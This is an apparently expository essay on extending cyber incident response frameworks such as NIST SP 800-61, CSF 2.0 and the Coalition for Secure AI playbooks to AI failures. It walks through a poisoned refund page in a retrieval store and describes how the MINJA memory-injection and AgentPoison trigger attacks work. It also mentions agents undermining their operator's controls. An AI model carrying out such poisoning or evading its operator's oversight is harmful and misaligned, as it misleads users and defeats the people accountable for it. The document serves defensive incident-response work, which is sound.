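# Adapting cyber incident response frameworks to AI failures

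## What incident responders do, and what they face in an AI system

Incident response is the work of noticing a problem in an organisation's computer systems, stopping it from spreading, removing its cause, putting the systems back into service and deciding what to change. Most security teams follow a written routine called the incident response lifecycle, which sets out in order how to prepare for incidents, handle them and learn from them. The routine developed around servers, laptops and networks, and the people who break into them.

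Organisations now also run AI systems, such as chat assistants that answer customers, and agents, which are models that take actions through software tools with limited human direction. Attackers target these systems, users misuse them, and sometimes they malfunction without any attack. An AI incident, in the broad sense, is any such attack, misuse or malfunction that causes harm or nearly does. Security guidance differs on how much of the established incident response routine works for these incidents. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what the routine is and which parts of an AI system can break.

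### Events, incidents and an ordinary case

An event is anything observable that happens in a system or network. The 2012 edition of the incident guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the examples of a user connecting to a file share and a firewall blocking a connection. Most events are unimportant, but an incident is a violation, or an imminent threat of one, of the organisation's security policies, acceptable-use policies or standard security practices. Part of a responder's job is to pick out the few real incidents from possible warning signs that can number in the millions each day.

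Definitions of "incident" differ in scope. *Incident Handler's Handbook* (Kral, 2012), a guide from the security training organisation SANS, includes power cuts and failed hardware. NIST excludes power failures. The current edition of its guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the definition in US federal law, under which an incident either jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or breaks a law or a security or use policy. All seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker, whereas one of the four in the 2012 edition involved only a user exposing sensitive information through a file-sharing service.

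This is mostly a drafting detail in ordinary security work, but it could matter a lot for AI. A chatbot that invents a refund policy has no attacker and damages no files, so it counts as an incident only under a generous reading of the policy clause. Such cases may be the most common kind. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 in which 95% involved no attacker. The sample came from public media, so it omits attacks that victims kept quiet, and it predates most of today's agents.

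An invented but ordinary case illustrates the rest of the vocabulary. An employee types her password into a fake login page. Two nights later, someone uses it to log in to a file server and installs malware, which starts copying documents out to the internet. The login is an event and looks like any other. In the morning, a monitoring tool flags odd traffic from the server, an analyst learns from the employee that she was asleep at the time of the login, and the team declares an incident.

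The next step is containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading or doing more harm before removing its cause. The team disconnects the affected server and disables the compromised account. Kral then has them copy the whole disk to preserve evidence that later steps will destroy. If the business can't do without the machine, they make temporary repairs while they build a clean one. Disconnecting a machine can cause further damage. NIST warned in 2012 that some malware pings another machine at intervals and overwrites or encrypts the drive once the pings fail.

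Eradication means removing the cause and whatever it left behind. Deleting the malware is the minimum, and Kral generally advises wiping the disk and reinstalling from an image that predates the attack. The team also has to reset the account's password, close any weakness the intruder used, and look for other machines the account touched.

Recovery means returning the system to normal service after checking that it is ready. Here the team restores the documents from a clean backup, tests the server and watches its logs more closely than usual, since attackers often come back to a machine they have already breached. Kral recommends that the system's owners decide when to restart it, on the team's advice, and that a review meeting be held within about two weeks.

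Incident responders rely on a known good state, recorded in the original disk image and a clean backup. An analyst can compare the server's files with these copies, and once they match, there is good reason to expect the server to behave as it did before.

### Six steps, then four phases

Kral's handbook describes the six phases that security people call the SANS cycle: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. *A Practical Example of Incident Response to a Network Based Attack* (SANS Institute, 2017) presents the same phases as the commonly accepted process. Preparation covers written policy, a contact list, tools, access rights for the responders and regular drills. Identification means noticing a deviation from normal operation, deciding whether it is an incident, and determining its extent. Kral recommends taking the steps in sequence because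 each builds on the one before.

The NIST guide goes back further than Kral's handbook. Its predecessor was NIST's *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability (CSIRC)* (1991), published when many organisations had no response team. *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Grance, Kent and Kim, 2004) replaced it as the first Special Publication 800-61. The guide has kept that number since, including in Revision 2 (August 2012) and Revision 3 (April 2025).

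NIST's Revision 2 has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. It groups the steps of the SANS cycle differently and adds a loop from the third phase back to detection. NIST expected teams to go back often, for example to check whether malware has infected more machines while they are still removing it from the first. In the case above, the analyst cleaning the file server finds the stolen account in the payroll server's logs as well, and the team has to repeat its analysis and containment before it can finish. A slower loop runs from the post-incident review back to preparation.

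### What NIST changed in 2025

For Revision 3, Nelson and colleagues dropped the four-phase cycle and rebuilt the guide on the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF 2.0), NIST's general scheme for managing security risk. The framework has six functions:

- Govern: setting the organisation's strategy, expectations and policy for security risk.
- Identify: understanding what its current risks are.
- Protect: putting safeguards in place.
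- Detect: finding and analysing possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: acting on an incident once someone has detected it.
- Recover: restoring the assets and operations that it affected.

Govern, Identify and Protect make up the preparation, though Nelson and colleagues make clear that these are much broader activities that also support incident response. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Improvement sits between preparation and response. It is formally a category within Identify, but lessons from every function can feed into it at any time and flow from there to all the others, so teams don't have to wait until an incident ends to make changes.

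The three schemes line up roughly as follows. The last two columns follow the mapping by Nelson and colleagues.

| SANS cycle | Revision 2 (2012) | Revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Identification | Detection and analysis | Detect, plus improvement |
| Containment, eradication, recovery | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond and Recover, plus improvement |
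| Lessons learned | Post-incident activity | Improvement |

Newcomers can confuse "identification" in the SANS cycle, which means spotting an incident, with "Identify" in CSF 2.0, which means knowing an organization's own risks before an incident occurs.

Nelson and colleagues explain the change by comparing past and present incidents. When NIST drew up the old cycle, incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Response could realistically be a separate, intermittent job for a separate group of people, who would review their work at the end. Incidents now happen often and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so lessons held until recovery is over may come too late to help. The work also involves lawyers, press officers, cloud providers and company leadership, not only incident handlers.

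That is mostly persuasive, although "a day or two" somewhat understates how long recovery used to take. In Revision 2, NIST already wrote that recovery from a large incident may take months. The four phases also remain in use. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever lifecycle model suits them. A year after Revision 3 came out, Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, still described SP 800-61 as a proven four-phase lifecycle in a workshop abstract (NIST, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026).

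The other change, which may matter more to someone dealing with a misbehaving model, is that Revision 3 no longer contains detailed instructions for carrying out the steps. Nelson and colleagues judged that such details change too often, and vary too much between technologies, to keep current in one fixed document, so they send readers to online resources instead. They list AI, along with privacy and safety, among the kinds of risk that should inform decisions during an incident, but none of their reasons for the redesign involves AI. A separate NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applies CSF 2.0 to AI. For SP 800-61 itself, Nelson (2026) was still asking, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, which example incidents would justify new guidance.

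### The parts of an AI system

A shop might run a support assistant on a large language model that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The shop is the deployer, meaning the organisation that builds a model into a product or process. The company that supplies the model is the provider. At least eight things behind the chat window can fail or come under attack.

- The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A thief can copy them, and an attacker who slips bad examples into the training data (data poisoning) can plant behaviour in them.
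- A fine-tune is a further, smaller round of training on narrower data, and also the altered model that results. If the shop fine-tunes on its old support chats, the bad habits in those chats can end up in the assistant.
- The system prompt is the block of instructions that the deployer places ahead of every conversation. One careless edit affects every customer from that moment on.
- The retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents, here the shop's policies and product pages, from which software copies relevant passages into the model's input. A false or outdated page can become a false answer.
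- Memory is text that the system saves from earlier conversations or tasks and feeds back in later ones. A bad entry can go on doing damage long after the conversation that produced it.
- The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, holds its context (the text the model is working from) and applies its permissions.
- Tools are the functions that the model can call through the harness, such as looking up an order or paying a refund.
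- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens with which those tools log in to other systems. They largely decide how much harm a misbehaving agent can do.

The last three are fairly ordinary software, and a responder who has dealt with a stolen access token has seen part of the problem before. The weights and the fine-tune are the least familiar. The system prompt, the retrieval store and memory fall in between, because they are plain text that anyone can read and delete, but they also steer what the model does.

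That last fact makes possible an attack with no close counterpart on the file server. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a product review in the retrieval store, and the model follows them as if they came from the deployer. No malware runs, and the attacker may never log in. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) lists prompt injection among the attacks on AI systems, along with model theft, data poisoning, supplier compromise and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's responses to reconstruct information about its training data.

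Even with no attacker, an AI model differs from a server in ways that affect every phase of the incident response lifecycle. A working server normally handles the same request the same way, but a language model's output can vary between runs, so a responder who replays the prompt that caused the incident may get a harmless reply. The model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code, so there is usually no faulty line to find and patch. Many products can also share one model, so a fault in the weights may appear in all of them at once, and a company that notices the fault in its product cannot repair the model.

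This affects the known good state most. In 2012, NIST advised responders to keep cryptographic hashes of critical files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A hash of the model's weights will still show whether someone has tampered with them, but not whether the model behaves acceptably, because an unaltered file may have contained the fault since the provider released it.

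### Three views of what to do

Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity, in another abstract for the NIST workshop, says most advice either treats AI as ordinary IT or tells organisations to start over, and he thinks both are wrong. The serious positions are less extreme. One is to keep the lifecycle and extend each phase. Lambros roughly takes this view, as does Saul, who writes that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle with new assets, people and failure modes. Another is to create a separate track for failures that have no attacker. The plan that Raunak and Cihon describe at NIST comes close to this, with updated security guidance for attacks on AI and a second set of recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The most radical is to give up discrete phases for harms that build up gradually across many users, on the grounds that such harms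 have no clear point of detection or recovery.

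## The case for keeping the cyber lifecycle and extending each phase

The first reason to keep the cyber lifecycle is that security teams already use it. A company with a security team has an on-call rota, rules for handling evidence, contacts in the legal department and someone with the authority to disconnect a machine. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the written response policy name the roles that hold this authority, which avoids arguments about it during an incident. Responding to an AI incident requires all of these arrangements too, and a new process would have to rebuild them.

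A separate process would also need a rule for deciding which incidents belong to it, and nobody may be able to apply that rule early on. When a support assistant starts giving customers false information, the cause could be a planted document, a colleague's careless edit or a model that misread a correct document, and responders have to investigate to find out which. Even if failures without an attacker turn out to need different treatment, there is a good argument for reporting all incidents to the same place.

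Most of an AI system is ordinary infrastructure, such as cloud servers and login credentials. Intruders can reach it, and responders can lock accounts and collect logs, in the same ways as on any other computer system.

Even the deployer's inability to repair the model has a precedent in cloud computing. Nelson and colleagues describe a shared responsibility model, in which a contract divides the work of incident response between a customer and its service provider. The contract should cover, for example, whether the provider may shut off a service immediately to contain an incident. They add that a provider may notice malicious activity before any single customer does, because it can compare events across customers, and that it can sometimes use what it learns from one customer's incident to protect the others. A company that supplies one model to thousands of deployers could do the same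 if it monitors how they use the model and has agreed to tell them what it finds.

### What would change in each phase

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in his abstract for the NIST workshop of May 2026, lists what is new in each of the four phases of Revision 2. In preparation, responders have to add models, training data and agents' tools to their inventory, and arrange to collect prompt logs and a baseline of the model's normal behaviour. In detection, they have to recognise failures such as data poisoning and silent drift, a gradual change in behaviour that may set off no alarm. Containment can mean choosing between stopping an agent halfway through a task, restoring an earlier model version and isolating a retrieval store that other systems depend on. Recovery depends on machine-learning engineers and data scientists, who may never have taken part in an incident response. Saul recommends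 planning, including exercises that involve those engineers before an incident.

Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity also keeps the lifecycle but is more worried about it. He thinks that agents open one crack in each phase:

- Signs of trouble move into the model's reasoning, where tools that watch network traffic won't find them.
- Containment has to limit what an agent is authorised to do, since cutting off part of the network may not stop it.
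- Recovery has to produce evidence for the people who govern the system, as well as a repaired system.
- Forensics fails unless the organisation has already captured what it needs to reproduce the agent's behaviour.

Lambros says that the lifecycle still applies, but also writes that these cracks widen "until current plans stop working". The two claims are compatible if the lifecycle is the order of the work and the plan is its content. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, focuses more on the content. He writes that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which is often short-lived and unlogged, and he offers a draft framework for investigating attacks on it. The framework would change much of what an analyst does during an investigation, but not where the investigation falls in the lifecycle.

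These are abstracts for talks by people whose employers sell cloud or security services. They show what experienced responders believe, but none compares teams that extended their old plan with teams that wrote a new one.

US agencies have so far mostly extended the old framework. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents under training or evaluation take uninstructed actions that undermine their operator's controls. These incidents can happen without an attacker, so they are a hard case for a framework built around intruders. The agencies still grouped the practices under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, and drew on Revision 3, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This is some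 evidence that the familiar order is useful, although the work under each heading may differ.

### Adding AI steps under existing outcomes

Revision 3 is easier to extend than its predecessor because it is organised by the outcomes in CSF 2.0, which divides each function into categories and each category into numbered results that an organisation should achieve. RS.MI-01, the first outcome in the Incident Mitigation category of the Respond function, reads in full "Incidents are contained", with no mention of servers or malware.

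Nelson and colleagues attach numbered recommendations, considerations and notes to many of the outcomes, and rate how much each outcome matters to incident response. They encourage organisations to adapt this material to their needs, and suggest that narrower groups could have their own versions. Someone who wants to add steps for AI can therefore put them under an existing outcome without changing the structure.

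The table does this for the outcomes that matter most once something has gone wrong. The middle column paraphrases Nelson and colleagues. The right-hand column illustrates how a security team could apply each outcome to AI, and NIST has not endorsed it.

| Code | Outcome | Reading for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| DE.AE-08 | Declare an incident when adverse events meet the defined criteria | Include harmful behaviour in the criteria, such as an assistant making promises that the company's terms rule out |
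| RS.AN | Investigate, to support the response, forensics and recovery | Save the prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and version numbers; rerun the failing input many times, since one good reply proves little |
| RS.MI-01 | Contain the incident | Withdraw a tool, credential, document source or feature; return to an earlier model or prompt; or switch the system off |
| RS.MI-02 | Eradicate the incident | Remove the bad document, memory entry, training data or fine-tune, and close the route by which it got in |
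| RC.RP-03 | Verify the integrity of backups and other restoration assets before using them | Check that the saved documents, prompt or model predate the fault, and test the model's behaviour as well as its hash |
| RC.RP-05 | Verify the restored assets, restore service and confirm normal operation | Test the rebuilt system with the input that failed and with rewordings of it |
| RC.RP-06 | Declare the end of recovery based on criteria, and complete the documentation | Set an acceptable failure rate in advance, and the number of trials needed to measure it |
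| ID.IM | Identify improvements across all the functions | Turn the failing input into a permanent test, and send the findings to whoever owns the prompt, the data and the model |

This neat fit is limited evidence, because the outcomes are so general that "Incidents are contained" would apply equally well to an oil spill. The recommendations that Nelson and colleagues attach to the outcomes are a harder test, and many of these assume a conventional break-in. Under RC.RP-03, they recommend checking backups for file corruption and for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack. A false policy document in a retrieval store may show neither. Their examples of incident types are data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service, so a team that uses only those has no category for a wrong answer from an AI system.

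Other recommendations carry over with almost no change. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, and distinguish between an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one with a two-week limit, and a permanent solution. This advice suits a team that has just added a hurried instruction to a system prompt. They also warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue unnoticed indefinitely. The same warning applies when several assistants share a bad document.

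### A poisoned refund page, from Govern to Recover

A hypothetical case shows how the outcomes are connected. A retailer's support assistant runs on a provider's language model and uses a retrieval store to answer policy questions. An automated job copies the retailer's help pages into that store every night. An attacker steals a contractor's password with a phishing email and publishes a help page that promises a full refund on any late order, without a return. The next morning the assistant begins promising these refunds, and both the attacker's accomplices and honest customers claim them.

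The work under Govern happens months earlier. The retailer's managers give the head of customer support the authority to switch the assistant off (GV.RR-02). The contract with the model provider sets out what each side must disclose about incidents (GV.SC-05), and the retailer includes the provider in its response planning (GV.SC-08).

Under Identify, the retailer keeps an inventory of the software, outside services and data behind the assistant (ID.AM-02, ID.AM-04 and ID.AM-07). The nightly copying job is the important entry, because without it responders may not realise that anyone who can edit a help page can also change what the assistant tells customers.

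The Protect function covers backups of the store (PR.DS-11), limits on who can publish help pages (PR.AA-05), and logs (PR.PS-04). An ordinary log records the contractor's login. The retailer also needs to log each of the assistant's replies, the pages the harness retrieved for that reply, and the versions of the model and system prompt in use. If the retailer hasn't set up this logging before an incident, the investigation may stall on its first day.

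In the Detect phase, the monitoring tools raise no alert at first, because the intruder used a valid password, the edit resembled routine work and no malware ran. On the second day, a refunds clerk notices that several customers are quoting a policy she has never heard of. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report possible incidents, and complaints like these could easily be the earliest warning a deployer gets. An analyst searches the logs and traces every false promise to the same page. She doesn't yet know that there is an attacker, but she declares an incident (DE.AE-08) because the retailer's criteria include commitments that contradict its approved terms.

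During Respond, the team keeps the assistant running because many customers use it only to track parcels. It sends refund questions to human staff, saves a copy of the page and the logs as evidence (RS.AN-07), and then removes the page from the store (RS.MI-01). The team traces the edit to the contractor's account through the page's history and finds the phishing email by talking to him (RS.AN-03). It then checks every other page that the account edited and every conversation that drew on any of those pages (RS.AN-08).

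Eradication (RS.MI-02) has to include the original help page, since the nightly job would otherwise copy it back into the store. The team also resets the contractor's password and deletes the false policy from any memory that the assistant keeps about returning customers. The promises are a less familiar problem because customers hold written offers of money. The lawyers have to decide which ones to honour, and someone has to tell the customers (RS.CO-02).

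The team begins the Recover phase by comparing a backup of the store with the approved policies before loading it (RC.RP-03), in case the intruder made earlier edits that nobody noticed. It then asks the rebuilt assistant about refunds in many wordings, repeating each several times because the assistant's replies vary (RC.RP-05). The head of customer support confirms that the service is back to normal, and the team keeps watching refund conversations (RC.RP-04). Once the assistant meets the target the retailer set in advance, the team closes the incident and writes a report (RC.RP-06).

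One improvement comes before that report. On the day the team identifies the stolen account, the retailer starts requiring a second person to approve any help page that feeds the assistant (ID.IM-03).

The lifecycle works well here, but this case is fairly easy because an intruder broke in, someone can find and delete the page that caused the failure, and a clean copy exists. Suppose instead that every page is correct and the model misreads the refund policy in one conversation out of fifty. The retailer can still declare an incident and send refund questions to staff, but the analyst has no edit history to follow, the team has nothing obvious to delete, and only the provider can change the model's weights.

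### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has begun its own extension of CSF 2.0. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), gives priorities and considerations for AI under each of the six functions. It isn't intended to replace existing frameworks, and it assumes that readers already have a security programme. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) cites an example from the Govern function, which is that the relevant teams should understand which business outcomes rely on AI and be able to assess its decisions and respond to its errors.

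Megas and colleagues divide the subject into three areas, all of which could come up at the retailer.

- Secure is about protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses, along with their data, suppliers and supporting infrastructure. Customer service is one of the examples in the draft, so the poisoned assistant belongs here.
- Defend is about using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts, suggesting what to do during an attack, locking systems down automatically and writing incident reports. The retailer would be doing this if it used a model to pick out the suspicious edit from thousands of routine ones.
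- Thwart is about preparing for attackers who use AI. If the attacker had a model write the phishing email, that part of the incident would fall here. Megas and colleagues expect such attacks to be faster and more numerous, which leaves defenders less time to put countermeasures in place.

The areas overlap because an AI tool that defends the network also needs protection. Secure is the most relevant area for a team whose own assistant has failed. It covers prompts, agents and training data as well as models, including parts that a conventional asset list might miss.

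Megas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerabilities in AI systems tend to be hard to predict and diagnose, and that some are difficult to fix because they are inherent in the model or its training data. This is a problem for keeping eradication as a step, because a framework can list it even when responders have no reliable way to achieve it. NIST is developing more detailed guidance in a companion project, which adapts its catalogue of security controls to generative AI, predictive AI and agents.

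The Profile is also unfinished. NIST released an initial preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. According to NIST's summary of a workshop that month, participants discussed, among other things, how stable the Profile would be over time. In August 2026, NIST's web page for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the Profile as a draft. The Profile may influence organisations before it is final. Mondaq's legal briefing *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

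### Where the cybersecurity guidance stops

Both NIST documents cover only cybersecurity. Megas and colleagues place everything else outside the Profile's scope.

At the May 2026 workshop, Nelson described three roles that AI can play in an incident. It can be the target, as the retailer's assistant was. It can be a deceiver, making an attacker's phishing more convincing or helping a defender run a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract intruders. Or it can be a force multiplier, letting an attacker run a campaign autonomously or helping a defender detect intrusions. In his slides, Nelson marked only the target as meeting the working definition of an incident that NIST shares with a CISA playbook. He put the deceiver outside the definition and left the force multiplier unclassified.

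Leaving out the deceiver probably makes little difference to responders. If a model wrote the email that fooled the contractor, the stolen password is still an incident, and the team has to reset it. The more serious gap is that none of the three roles fits an AI system that fails by itself. An assistant that misreads a correct refund page is not the target of an attack and is not helping an attacker or a defender.

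The October 2026 practices cover part of this gap, but only for agents that depart from their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies call such a departure a control incident when the agent's actions are significant and compromise the operator's limits or oversight. They treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed. So if the attacker had hidden a command in the help page and the assistant had paid out refunds in response, the retailer would mainly have an ordinary security incident. An incident caused by the assistant misreading the refund page would be hard to fit into either category.

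Supporters of the lifecycle can answer that organisations write their own incident criteria under DE.AE-08, so the retailer can include harmful malfunctions. Published AI incident playbooks show how to turn the general approach into instructions. Such criteria and playbooks are enough to get a malfunction reported, declared and usually contained. They help less with eradication and recovery, where most existing advice concerns breached accounts, infected machines and damaged files. NIST plans separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, which may become a second part of SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

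## What the published AI incident playbooks tell responders to do

A playbook is a set of instructions for handling one kind of incident, such as ransomware or a stolen laptop. It is written in advance so that whoever is on call doesn't have to work out the steps under pressure. Several organisations have now published playbooks, or broader response guides, for AI. They are a useful check on the case for extending the lifecycle, because a playbook has to name what to switch off and who does it, while a framework can list containment as an outcome without saying how to achieve it.

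### CISA's playbook and its tabletop exercises

CISA's January 2025 playbook is mainly about communication. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), it guides AI providers, developers and adopters on voluntarily sharing AI-related security information with the agency and its partners. They share it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which the agency works with companies and other governments. The retailer with the poisoned refund page could use this playbook to decide what to tell others about the attack, but it would need a different one to repair its assistant.

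The playbook followed two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an invented incident and decided what each of them would do. The first took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). More than 50 people from government agencies and companies took part, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. CISA lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants.

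The organisers had a fairly conventional idea of an incident. *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (Friedman, 2024) reports that participants concentrated on events that damage an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or are about to, and on events that do the same to another system which the AI enables or creates. That description doesn't obviously require an attacker, so it would arguably cover an agent that corrupts a database by mistake.

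The fictional incident in the exercise seems to have been an attack. Axios reported a few days afterwards that CISA had not disclosed the scenario, which is normal for such exercises. The Alston Privacy blog says CISA has published it, so the agency may have released it later. The blog describes AI-assisted phishing and an attacker who tricks an employee into downloading a malicious generative model into the company's systems. This is an easy case for the established lifecycle, since responders can look for the downloaded file and remove it much as they would malware.

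According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, both exercises were meant to identify what information people need to share in an AI incident beyond what they share in a conventional one, and how government and industry should work together. The agency planned to put the lessons into the playbook, so the exercises are good evidence that practitioners influenced the drafting, but they did not test the finished document.

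### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is much more useful to someone who has to fix a system. The coalition is an open industry project, and the framework's editors include staff from Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and Trend Micro. The framework is for security leaders, engineers, incident responders, compliance staff and project managers, and it includes a guide to which parts each group should read.

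The framework keeps the cyber lifecycle, or rather several versions of it. One table matches the six functions of CSF 2.0 to the SANS cycle, the executive summary has five phases, and the detailed workflow has the four from Revision 2. The differences are mostly in the grouping. The AI-specific advice is more useful:

- Under Govern, decide who may put new model weights into production.
- Under Protect, encrypt checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights.
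- Under Respond, swap the model for a safe earlier copy, slow down access to it and revoke leaked keys.
- Under Recover, rebuild or retrain from a trusted baseline, and check the result against performance and fairness thresholds before a full relaunch.

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is unclear about what counts as an incident. Instead of a single definition, it gives broad lists of examples, including declining accuracy, harmful outputs, biased decisions and decisions that nobody can justify. The example under "Rogue Agentic AI" is an assistant that closes a curtain because its user said thanks. But the scope note at the end excludes fairness, bias detection, safety and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and the triage step requires responders to confirm that they have a security incident.

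If an AI assistant misreads a correct refund page, the responder would find "unexpected/harmful outputs" on the first list but might then have to close the case at triage. The most likely explanation is that several drafters had different ideas of the scope. It is safest to treat this as a security framework, and an organisation that wants it to cover malfunctions would need to change the triage step.

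#### Who may take the model offline

In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample responsibility chart, the incident commander, who runs the response, makes the decision. An AI engineer carries it out, legal and compliance staff advise, and the communications team is informed.

This guidance is clear enough to copy into a company's plan, but it lacks two things. The coalition tells organisations to set decision thresholds in advance but suggests none, so the commander has no guidance on how many bad answers justify a shutdown. The chart also has no column for the product's owner. In the refund case, the head of customer support was the person who could judge how many parcel-tracking customers a shutdown would strand. The coalition tells readers to adapt the chart, and adding a product owner column would be an obvious first change.

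#### What the provider and the consumer each do

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework divides duties between providers and "consumers". Consumers are application developers and the organisations that use their products, so the term includes most deployers. Providers are responsible for the underlying model's robustness and safety training, the security of the servers that run it, and standard guardrails. Consumers are responsible for prompts and context, filtering within the application, compliance monitoring and incident detection.

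Most of these duties are about preventing incidents. They don't specify how quickly a provider must answer a deployer who reports a fault, whether it must hand over logs, or who pays for retraining. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves such matters to contracts, which it says must define each party's role in an incident. A large customer may be able to negotiate those terms, but a small business that buys model access on standard terms probably can't.

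Assigning detection to the consumer is also only partly right, because the provider is better placed to notice a rare fault that many products share.

#### Containing, removing and restoring

The most practical part of the framework matches containment measures to the kind of system:

- For a plain language model, check inputs more strictly, filter the content and reduce the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.
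- For a model with memory, reset the memory, isolate the session and purge the conversation history.
- For a system with a retrieval store, quarantine the suspect source and check what the software retrieves.
- For an agent, disable tools and tighten its permissions.

Most of this advice is sensible, but lowering the temperature can make some failures worse. A lower temperature makes the model's answers more consistent, which helps if bad answers are rare and the usual answer is right. If the usual answer is wrong, customers will get it more often.

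The Coalition for Secure AI wants responders to make forensic copies before they contain an incident, including of the retrieval database and the model's weights. A deployer that rents a model over the internet has no access to the weights, but it can still save the raw outputs, which the coalition considers essential because a rerun may not reproduce them.

The framework gives less detail on eradication. Its instructions for bad data are to remove it and rebuild the embeddings, the numerical representations that let software search text by meaning. For a bad model, responders are to return to a secure version and strengthen the guardrails. Retraining comes up elsewhere, for incidents that involved training data. These steps replace the faulty weights or add controls around them, but none removes a learned behaviour from them. Returning to a secure version also requires the organisation to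 know which version is secure, and the framework has no procedure for finding out.

For recovery, the coalition recommends a gradual return to service with verification criteria, approvals and closer monitoring. It doesn't propose any criteria, so each team has to decide for itself what failure rate is low enough.

### One playbook, step by step

The framework also contains six sample playbooks written in CACAO, a format for security procedures that lets software read them and run some steps automatically. The playbook for poisoned training data covers only detection. A program scans the data for shifts in its distribution or odd labels, then a person reviews the scores and judges how likely poisoning is. The workflow ends there, even if the person concludes that someone poisoned the data.

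The memory-injection playbook is more complete. It covers MINJA, an attack that researchers demonstrated on agents that save past conversations and reuse them as examples. The attacker needs only an ordinary user account. He asks questions that look harmless but lead the agent to write out faulty reasoning, for example from one patient's ID to a false conclusion about treatment. The agent saves this exchange. When a doctor later asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the exchange as an example and repeats the false reasoning.

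The Coalition for Secure AI sets out the response as follows:

1. Monitoring software checks new memory entries for changes in meaning, duplicates and suspicious linking steps in the reasoning.
2. If an entry looks suspicious, the response continues. If not, it ends.
3. The team suspends access to the affected part of the memory and cuts the session off from users.
4. Security analysts receive a copy of the memory, the logs and the questions that the attacker may have asked.
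5. The analysts compare the entry with earlier, harmless chains of reasoning to confirm that it is malicious.
6. The team deletes or relabels the entry. If the attack changed how the agent plans, the team also resets or retrains the agent.
7. Someone records the incident in a database for later review.

A security team could understand this incident response without learning a new process. Responders contain the incident before analysing it in detail, as they should when the memory could mislead another user at any moment, and the analysts get their copy of the evidence before anyone deletes it.

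The playbook's gaps come after the deletion. It has no step for finding the people who received false answers before the team noticed, so the doctors in the example would not learn that the advice was wrong. It also doesn't have the team block the attacker's account or search for his other entries, even though the Coalition for Secure AI warns in its account of MINJA that malicious reasoning may spread through shared memory and tools. Finally, it doesn't have the team test the agent before users get it back. Ordinary tests would be little help because, as the coalition points out, they miss a planted memory unless they include the kind of question that triggers it. The team would have to ask about the patient whose ID appears in the deleted entry.

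The other playbooks have similar gaps. In the prompt injection playbook, the response depends on where the malicious text came from. The team suspends the session if a user typed the text, filters or removes the document if the text was in one the system retrieved, and takes the agent offline if the text was in the agent's configuration. Every branch then leads to an alert and a log entry. The playbook has no step for recovering any refunds the agent has already paid out.

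Only one of the six playbooks includes notifying customers and regulators. It covers stolen cloud credentials and is based on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which did not involve an AI model. None of the playbooks for an AI system that gives people bad answers includes notifying customers, which security teams have learned to do after a data breach.

Most of these playbooks also start when monitoring software detects something suspicious, but some attacks are designed to avoid detection. The Coalition for Secure AI includes a playbook for AgentPoison, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory or retrieval store and activates them with a short trigger phrase. According to the playbook's summary of the research, the planted records were retrieved at least 82% of the time and the full attack succeeded at least 63% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no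 more than 1%. The trigger reads like normal text and got past the existing defences the researchers tried. The playbook gives reasonable instructions for isolating and purging the records, but a team may never notice the attack and so never use them.

### Finding the part that failed

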